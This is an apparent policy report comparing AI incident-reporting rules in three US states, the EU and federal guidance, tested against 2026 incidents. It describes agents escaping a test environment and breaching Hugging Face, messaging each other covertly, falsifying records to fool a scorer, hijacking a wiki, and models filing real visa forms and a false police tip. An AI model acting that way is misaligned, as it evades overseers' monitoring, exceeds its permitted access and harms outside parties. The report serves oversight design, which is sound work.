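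- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three categories require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it to the state until the theft led to an injury. The second category sets the highest bar because it requires a catastrophe, and an emergency office would have little need for a report to learn of one.

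Only the deception category can give early warning. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why few events are likely to meet all its conditions. Suppose a coding model switches off a log that was slowing it down. It may have been hiding its actions or just removing an obstacle, and the developer might need weeks of investigation to find out which. The developer must then decide whether the behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, which experts could argue about indefinitely. Arnold and Llerena object that it makes little sense to require this information before anyone has to file a report, because reports are supposed to produce it.

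The wording also covers only deception of the developer. If an AI agent used by a bank deceived the bank's monitoring system, the fourth category wouldn't apply. For models below the compute threshold, California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents but don't require it.

### When the clock starts

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
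| Recipient | Cal OES | DIGIT, the AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who else may receive the report | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other government bodies | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
| First annual summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

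The deadlines in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* look the same but could produce different results. Suppose a model causes an injury on day 0. By day 14 the developer's engineers have logs that point clearly to the model, and on day 30 an internal committee formally concludes that the event was a critical safety incident. In Illinois the report would be due by day 17. On a strict reading, the same deadline would apply in New York, but a company could argue that its 72 hours began with the committee's decision, which would give it until day 33. In California the deadline would be day 29 or day 45, depending on when the developer "discovered" the incident.

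An imminent risk of death or serious physical injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours in all three states. That notice goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, so the office responsible for AI may not receive it first.

None of these deadlines starts at the event itself, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time to report. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed it in late September, and a 72-hour deadline does little good if it starts two months after the event.

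### A "short and plain" statement

The state reporting forms have fields for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but no separate field for the model's name. A developer could probably comply by writing that on 3 March a model in internal use altered monitoring records to hide its actions, and that this demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

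A regulator would want to know much more. Arnold and Llerena list questions about how hard the test environment was to escape, what the developer had told the model to do, and whether the model had the safeguards of a public version. They would also ask how the company detected the problem, how long it took to stop it, whether similar events had happened before, and when the company planned to restart the work. The state laws let a developer file an amended report if it learns more, but they don't require one. In California, Cal OES has no specific power under SB 53 to demand a follow-up.

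A short first report is fine if a longer one follows. Wei and Heim suggest this two-stage system for severe incidents in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The first report lets officials decide whether they need to respond, and the company adds details as it investigates. The states have adopted the first stage and made the second optional.

The recipients have different strengths. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page of the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, links to California's reporting portal. The center is well suited to reports about hacked servers, but less obviously to reports about pathogens. The Illinois agency handles emergencies and homeland security, according to the definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Members of the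 public can also report incidents in all three states. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

All three states exempt developers' incident reports from public-records requests. The public instead gets an annual summary that combines and anonymises the reports. New York's summaries start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Because so few companies train frontier models, a detailed account of one dramatic incident might identify the developer even without naming it, and a vaguer account wouldn't teach other developers much. Cal OES also has no express authority to warn another developer whose models might fail in the same way.

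### Quarterly summaries of internal risk

California, New York and Illinois all require large frontier developers to submit quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. These summaries matter more for early warning than incident reports do, because they are due even when nothing has gone wrong. A developer can choose a different schedule on its own in California, but needs the state's agreement in New York and Illinois.

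California's SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, requires a developer to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of these risks, but it doesn't specify what an assessment must cover or how thorough it must be. A developer can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing less, as the think tank LawAI points out in its recommended amendments to the law.

A company that tests its internal models carefully can look more dangerous than one that doesn't, even when their models are equally dangerous and both companies comply with the reporting rules. For example, one company might spend a month testing whether its model can evade monitoring, steal its own weights and help with a biological weapon, find problems with the first two, and send Cal OES a worrying twenty-page report. The other might ask its model a few dozen questions, find nothing, and send a one-paragraph report.

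As a partial safeguard, SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, which must cover internal use. A company that promised monthly tests and skipped them would break the law. But each company writes its own framework, so it can choose to promise less. The ban on materially false or misleading statements doesn't help much either, because a company that barely tested for an ability can truthfully say it found no evidence of it.

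Periodic reports are still a good idea. Arnold and Llerena cite an argument from METR and other evaluators that a regular schedule saves work and avoids rushed assessments just before a release. The summaries need a minimum set of contents, such as results for each category of catastrophic risk, the exact version tested, and the number of expert hours spent on the tests, which would make a half-hearted assessment easy to spot.

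### The European duty

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the weak point is the definition. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
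- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

EU legislators wrote this definition of a serious incident for AI systems, meaning products with a particular purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. They added the rules for general-purpose models later, after ChatGPT appeared, and reused the definition without adapting it. It fits some harms well. If a model contributes to a single death, its provider must report it, whereas the American states' second category requires harm on a much larger scale. But "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading an AI agent could break into a company's servers and copy its files without causing a serious incident.

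The Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that interpret the term to include serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model or the hardware it runs on. These include cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", where someone copies out the model's weights or the model does so itself. Theft of the weights is therefore reportable in Europe even before anyone is hurt, unlike in California. The guidelines mostly describe attacks on models, but LawAI argues that the "self" in "self-exfiltration" shows the model can also be the attacker.

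The Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, follows the same approach and sets deadlines for a two-stage reporting system, which the American states lack. A signatory must send an initial report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. The final report must include the chain of events, the model involved and a root cause analysis that covers any safeguards that failed.

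Neither the Code nor the guidelines bind companies or courts. A provider that hadn't signed the Code could insist on the literal definition and might win. LawAI argues persuasively that a court should read the definition in light of the Act's purpose, but long before any court rules, a company's lawyers will have to decide whether to report.

Because the Act may not cover purely internal models, the AI Office might never learn of an incident that involves only those models. The Act probably does cover a model in development if its developer intends to sell it in Europe, although some lawyers think the Commission can't enforce the rules until the model launches. If an internal model and a marketed one both contribute to an incident, the report on the marketed model should cover the internal one too, because it would otherwise omit relevant information. LawAI makes this argument about the July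 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's test agents used both kinds of model.

The AI Office can share some of what it learns with the United States or another country if the two sides have a confidentiality agreement. That could help a US state that had received only a short paragraph about the same event on its own form.

### Federal practices and a process in progress

The American federal guidance has the broadest definition and the least legal force. NIST's CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which concerns agents, models that can use tools and act on their own. It uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI.

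A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. The definition applies whether or not the agent affects anyone outside the company, and covers development, testing and ordinary use. Examples include moving physical machinery without authorisation, contacting outsiders or making a financial transaction. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

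If an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, the guidance treats its actions as instructed, so they don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. This helps anyone studying loss of control separate models that go wrong by themselves from models that people have misled. But it also leaves out a large part of catastrophic risk, such as a model that follows a terrorist's instructions to help make a pathogen.

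The agencies recommend ten voluntary practices, from limiting an agent's access to running drills and notifying government. Hoefer highlights the advice on evidence. Companies should preserve records, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before resuming work. The guidance also describes channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. It lets each company set its own severity scores, so two companies could grade the same event differently.

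The White House may add a firmer reporting requirement. In October 2026 its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The process would cover more than control incidents, including jailbreaks, in which people get a model to ignore its safeguards. It will have to specify whether "immediately" means hours or days, and what happens to a company that doesn't report an incident.

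A federal process could also replace the state reports. All three state laws let a developer follow a federal rule or guidance document instead, once the state has designated it as at least equivalent. The federal document doesn't have to require any notice to the state, so if Cal OES designated one, it could lose the reports it was set up to receive. But a developer that chose this option would break California law if it failed to meet the federal standard, so even voluntary guidance would become binding on that developer. In Illinois, the federal document must also require independent audits.

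### What the reports would tell a regulator

The table shows how the rules would apply to four invented events at a developer with a frontier model. The EU entries assume that the Act covers the model and that the Commission's reading is correct.

| Event | State incident report | EU serious-incident report | Federal control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spy copies the weights; nobody gets hurt | No | Yes | No, because a person did it |
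| An agent escapes a test environment but does no outside damage | Only if it deceived the developer and showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear | Yes |
| Evaluators find that an internal model can help a novice make a pathogen | No | Doubtful | No |
| A customer uses the model to make a chemical weapon that seriously injures 60 people | Yes | Yes | No, because the customer instructed it |

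None of the incident rules clearly covers the third event, the pathogen example, so an American state would still depend on the quarterly summary.

Of the six questions, a state incident report mostly covers the fifth, what has gone wrong, and usually only after the harm has occurred. It names the developer, but the state usually knows about that developer already. It also indicates whether the incident involved internal use, but not how many people use the model or for what. It may describe only the abilities the model showed during the incident, and it needn't explain which safeguard failed. The final report under the European Code would be much more informative about safeguards because it includes the root cause. Neither report has to describe the developer's plans. A good quarterly summary could cover abilities, safeguards and even plans, but its quality is up to the developer.

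### Near misses in other industries

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare. They found strong support for collecting reports of near misses. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, about 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. Reporting only harmful incidents would have left out that 82%. Another estimate put near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event.

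A nurse who catches the wrong drug just before giving it has revealed the same weakness that would have killed the patient. It is less clear that an AI agent's escape from a test environment has the same causes as a disaster that kills thousands, partly because no such disaster has happened. Near misses in AI are probably better evidence about controls, such as whether a monitor detected the escape and how long people took to stop it, than about how likely a catastrophe is.

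A near-miss report is also useful only if it explains what happened. Wei and Heim stress that near-miss reporting needs clear definitions and enough background, such as how the user and the AI system interacted. A count of agent escapes would mean little unless readers also knew how many agents the company ran and how hard they were to contain.

### Compulsory and voluntary channels

Mandatory reporting works fairly well for severe, visible harm. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database were ones that manufacturers had to file. A study of data breaches found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the requirement discouraged careless practices.

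Companies also exploit vague rules and exemptions. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. When American regulators investigated car defects under unclear disclosure rules, manufacturers denied that the problems existed or were related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for those same problems. The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" gives an AI developer at least as much room to argue.

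Voluntary channels can collect reports of smaller events that compulsory rules miss. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. It is run by NASA rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. NASA also consulted the industry early in the design.

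The Federal Railroad Administration copied the idea, with NASA again handling the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part. Wei and Heim think participation could easily be as low in AI. Developers compete fiercely, guard technical details, and have almost no unions like those that help run some of the FAA's other programmes. A voluntary federal channel for AI near misses might therefore attract one or two cooperative companies and reveal nothing about the rest.

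Wei and Heim also found that few reporting systems both help people learn from incidents and hold companies accountable, since people are less frank with an office that can punish them. Illinois sends every incident report to its attorney general, who is also the only official who can sue a company for failing to report. That should improve compliance with the narrow legal duty, but it discourages companies from reporting near misses. Cal OES looks better suited to receiving candid reports because it is an emergency office, although it can pass them to state and federal agencies. Legal protection for companies that report would help, but a separate body that handles near misses and has no power to penalise would probably help more.

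More reporting channels also mean more paperwork. A developer could soon have to report one serious incident to three states, the EU and the federal government. The US Coast Guard runs a National Response Center that takes reports of oil spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwards each one to the right agency. A similar center for AI would save developers time during an emergency, and could build on Narayan's proposal for states to share reports through an existing platform.

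### Public databases of AI harms

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database or to similar collections such as AIAAIC and the AI Vulnerability Database. Their editors check submissions and publish the results. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches the news for incidents.

There is little overlap between the incidents these databases cover and those the frontier reporting laws cover. A public database can record a case like the $25.6 million financial fraud that criminals carried out with the help of general-purpose AI, but that loss would fall far below the damage threshold in the state laws. Conversely, if an internal model deceived its developer, the incident might never appear in a public database, because no outsider would know about it.

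Wei and Heim call independent incident databases a good first step but find that they often lack the technical details needed to prevent a repeat. Most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society, not from the companies that hold the logs. Eight of the nine industries they studied use other reporting systems besides independent databases. The databases are mainly useful for catastrophic-risk oversight as an inexpensive check on developers. If journalists kept finding agents that had caused damage, and the developer had reported none, an official would have a reason to contact the developer.

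### Reporting beyond frontier developers

Frontier developers sometimes don't know what happens to their models, and some dangerous incidents involve other models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available AI models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of an open-weight model may be unable to detect such a worm, and whoever built the worm is unlikely to report it.

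Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the developer to the businesses that build and run agents. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, because none of these can be inferred from training compute. They also warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. This is a good reason to collect reports from people affected by an incident, as well as from the company that questions its own model.

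Other industries provide some support for wider reporting. When the FAA studied reports of aircraft hitting birds and other animals, most came from one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If AI follows that pattern, a company that sells an AI assistant will often learn of a problem before the developer of the underlying model, and well before any regulator.

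The objection to requiring businesses to report every odd action by an agent is that there would be too many reports. Hundreds of thousands of agent tools are already available, and a small state office would be swamped with reports of minor errors such as cancelled meetings and misdirected emails. A rights regulator might want many of those reports, but they would make it harder for someone looking for the next worm to find it.

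A narrower duty would avoid most of this. It could require businesses that host or deploy agents to report only when an agent, without instructions, broke into another organisation's systems, copied itself to another computer or resisted an attempt to stop it. People can observe these events without estimating catastrophic risk or knowing how much compute went into the model. California could start by requiring Cal OES to review any report of such an event that members of the public submit through its existing portal.

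## What each rule would have revealed about the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. California's incident law and the EU's reporting duty both applied to OpenAI by then. Enough is now public to compare what happened with what officials would have learned under each rule. Several smaller incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic expose gaps that the breach doesn't.

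### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from the technical report on the breach that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training runs leave messages for one another and reach the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI, by about 26 May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about an evaluation, and on-call staff decide it can continue | OpenAI's on-call responders |
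| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and shut the service down | OpenAI's responders; their leaders miss the significance |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking evaluations | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 16 July at the latest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous agent attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
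| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI stops the tests, links its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| 10 August | A Cal OES official says the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | The public |

On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By then, OpenAI staff had been seeing related behaviour for seven weeks.

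Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI also notified the AI Office, though exactly when is unclear.

OpenAI let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their access. The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted.

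The agreed scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the alert on 19 July. It also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. Mission Local adds that the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The independent evidence on what the agents did is therefore good, but the account of who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, comes from OpenAI.

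METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator who didn't need an invitation would have had less reason to worry about this.

### Each measure against the breach

The deadlines in this table assume that the clock started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach.

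| Measure | In force in July 2026? | What the developer would have filed, and by when | Questions it would have answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York register | No, it starts in January 2027 | Company name, owners and three contacts, before the breach | Who is building it |
| Bank-style model inventory | No rule required one | An entry in OpenAI's own files for each model, from its first use outside the training team | What it can do, where people use it, what protects it |
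| EU compute notice | Yes | A notice for the released model around the start of training; probably nothing for the internal one | Who is building it, what comes next |
| US compute survey proposed in 2024 | No, the government never finished it | Quarterly answers on both models, if they passed 10^26 operations | Who is building it, what it can do, what protects it, what comes next |
| Cloud customer checks | No rule covered an American developer | Nothing | None |
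| State incident report | Only in California | Nothing, according to Cal OES; otherwise a short statement by 4 August, or by 23 July under the New York and Illinois rules | What has gone wrong, in outline |
| State quarterly summary | Only in California | A summary of any assessment of internal-use risk, probably by October | Depends on what OpenAI assessed |
| EU serious-incident report | Yes | A first report by 25 July, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | What has gone wrong, which safeguards failed, part of what the model can do |
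| Federal incident practices | No, agencies published them in October | A voluntary notice with no fixed date | What has gone wrong |

A register of developers would have been more useful than its row suggests. On 16 July, Hugging Face didn't know whose agent had attacked it. An official with a contact at every large developer could have asked them all that afternoon to check their logs. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up an OpenAI hostname, so the official might have needed to call only OpenAI.

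Public records in Europe were less complete. In August, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Dublin research lab AIAL, found that OpenAI had published a training-data summary, which the AI Act requires, for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model involved in the breach. AIAL accepts that Sol may not need its own summary if it is built on Luna.

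An inventory would have recorded the most useful information before the breach. It would have shown that a few OpenAI staff were using a powerful internal model and that its usual safeguards were off during tests. The 27 June alert might have appeared under exceptions to policy. But OpenAI would have kept that entry in its own files, so an examiner would have seen it only by visiting at the right time, and would then have had to take the alert more seriously than OpenAI did.

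Cloud customer checks would have revealed nothing, since OpenAI's identity was already known. They might even have misled investigators, because the agents worked partly through outsiders' accounts, using login details that had leaked onto the internet. An identity check on such an account would have returned the name of its innocent owner.

### Why California received no report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Nobody was injured, so the only category that might have applied was deception of the developer.

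KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena argue, more convincingly, that the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception, whereas this one measured hacking skills. They were less sure that deception had occurred, because in July the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

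METR's report, published 16 days after the hearing, showed that agents had researched ways to alter or delete their own records. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. This strengthens the argument that the deception category applied, although the agents seem to have been trying to fool an automated scorer more than OpenAI's staff. The findings don't settle whether the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to meet. Cal OES had stated its position before the best evidence on deception was public, and it had no specific power under SB 53 to demand that evidence.

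At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Such a narrow definition predictably leads to this uncertainty. If a developer files nothing, the state can't tell whether the developer had no incidents, had incidents that didn't qualify, or broke the law.

Even California's short form would have added a little to what the public knew, because it must include the date of the attack. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had disclosed the exact date.

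The European report would eventually have had to explain the cause. OpenAI's investigation found evidence that training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour behind the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Other developers could use that finding to check their own training. But the company writes the European report too, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation.

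### The report that could have come before the breach

A report about the events of 5 July could have done more good than any report about Hugging Face. By then, OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken over an internal service. No outsider had suffered harm, so the state laws would not have required a report, and EU law probably wouldn't have either. The takeover looks like a clear control incident under the definition that federal agencies published in October.

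If the state laws had used the federal definition, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. If the deadlines had run from 26 May, when one team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, even the 15-day deadline would have required a report by 10 June.

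An early report would have helped only if someone had followed up. An official who received one on 8 July would have needed to ask whether the evaluations had restarted (they had, on 7 July) and whether the agents could still reach the internet.

According to The Decoder, a METR report from May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which internal agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some escapes from test environments. The report was based partly on confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The state laws would probably have covered few of these incidents, if any. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition.

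### Why a released model mattered in Europe

Two models took part in the breach. An internal research model carried out most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, played a smaller part.

The internal model alone might not have triggered the EU duty. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 explains in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). A separate clause exempts research and testing before release, and Küsters concludes from it in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules altogether.

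Sol's involvement is the best answer to this argument. DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology firms, points out that Sol is available in Europe, so OpenAI has a duty to secure it and report serious incidents. Sol also played more than a minor part in the breach. By OpenAI's account, one agent running on Sol executed code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

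The duty attaches to the model, which stays the same when the filters around it are switched off. OpenAI could object that these agents weren't the product it sells because they ran without the commercial version's safeguards, but that objection seems fairly weak.

If OpenAI had tested only the internal model that week, Hugging Face could have suffered much the same damage, but the case for a report would have been much weaker. It would have depended partly on whether OpenAI planned to sell the model in Europe, because the Act probably covers unreleased models intended for sale there. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the internal model "pre-release", which sounds like a future product. A week later, it clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

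MLex (2026) describes another possible route. The research exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but it is unclear whether that includes cases where a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. An accidental test would seem to count, although the drafters presumably had planned trials in mind. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare), Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future breaches may not be. They are probably right, which is worrying because the most capable models are often unreleased.

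### RubyGems: disputed facts and no report

On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempts to exploit flaws.

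A European Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly, since it did report the more serious breach at Hugging Face.

There was no report, but it is less clear whether OpenAI broke the rules. The Commission's guidelines cover serious cybersecurity breaches, and a failed attempt may not count as one. Under the federal guidance, it could count as a control incident or a near miss, depending on what the agents did. The state laws wouldn't cover it. In practice, OpenAI decided both what had happened and whether the law applied. An office that also took reports from the operators of affected websites could at least have compared their logs with OpenAI's.

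It can be hard to tell even whether a company has reported an incident. In the spring, OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed receiving a report, but Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the case. A public list of incident reports and their dates, even without their contents, would settle such questions.

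### Visa forms and a police tip

Anthropic asked a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Hoefer reports that Anthropic itself told the government about the episode and disclosed it publicly in October.

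Almost none of the legal definitions cover the visa forms, because the model hurt nobody, broke into no systems and, as far as is known, deceived no one at Anthropic. But the federal guidance seems to cover the episode, since the model crossed from a test into a live government process without instructions. The same failure with a payment system or a laboratory's ordering page could be much worse. The dates also show the value of reporting near misses. If Anthropic had noticed and investigated the May applications, it could have prevented the August ones.

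In July, the Philadelphia police received a false tip from another Anthropic model. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. California's law would not have required a report, even though the police might have sent officers to someone's door. The federal guidance lists contacting outsiders without instructions as an example of a control incident.

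### Detecting, recognising and reporting

An incident can go unreported because the company hasn't noticed it, because staff noticed it but didn't understand it, or because the company understood it but hasn't told anyone. A reporting deadline mainly addresses the third case.

Most of the delay over the police tip came from slow detection. Anthropic took about two months to notice the message, then at most a couple of weeks to tell the police. A stricter reporting deadline would have saved a few days. Better logs and routine checks of what agents send to outsiders could have saved weeks. So could a well-publicised way for the police to ask developers whether their agents had sent a strange message.

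OpenAI failed to recognize the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. By about 26 May, one team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but the company didn't connect its agents with the attack until 55 days later. On 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't appreciate how significant the agents' messages to one another were. The reporting deadline should therefore run from when any employee has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, as the New York and Illinois wording could allow, and staff should have to pass those facts on.

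Fischer and Presta give an example of slow reporting. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, it waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A duty to send a short first report would have addressed this delay, especially if the law had named the recipient.

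### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which learned of the discovery from the Americans, confirmed that it was new and valid.

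The statement reports a capability, not an incident. Nothing in it suggests that a model broke its limits or caused harm, so the state incident laws, the EU's serious-incident duty and the federal definition of a control incident do not appear to apply. Neither a registry, a compute notice nor a cloud provider's records would have revealed what the models had found.

Among the rules in force, California's quarterly summary comes closest to revealing what happened, since it covers risks from internal use. But the state's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks by largely unsupervised models and doesn't clearly cover a model that gives a person the means to carry one out. A company could therefore reasonably leave out a cryptographic discovery, and a company that included it might not report it until months later.

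Under the American compute survey proposed in 2024, the government could have asked about such a discovery, at least for models above the compute threshold, but it might have waited about three months for an answer.

The US government therefore learned of the weaknesses because two companies chose to tell it. They appear to have acted responsibly, but they decided when to speak, how much to say and which government to tell first. A third developer that made the same discovery could have stayed silent without clearly breaking any of these rules.

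A duty to report such discoveries would need a different procedure from the one in an incident law. The developer should call a national cybersecurity agency within a day or so and deliver the details in person, because a written description in a state's reporting portal would be worth stealing.

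## Access to unreleased models and the people to test them

When a company reports a dangerous discovery, an agency has to judge whether the company is right, and a written description gives it little evidence. Engineers can count a model's training operations fairly closely, but no comparable count exists for its capabilities. Two competent teams can test whether the same model helps with a pathogen and reach opposite conclusions because they used different versions, gave the model different tools, or had different people asking the questions.

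Safeguards are even harder to describe on a form, since their strength depends on who attacks them and for how long. By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But its experts needed about forty times as long to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse as they did for a model released six months earlier. A filing would probably have described both models' safeguards in much the same words.

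### What it takes to measure one ability

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that could be dangerous. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

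The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which chemicals to use, and the stock list included irrelevant ones. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups so the graders couldn't tell who had used AI. The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance.

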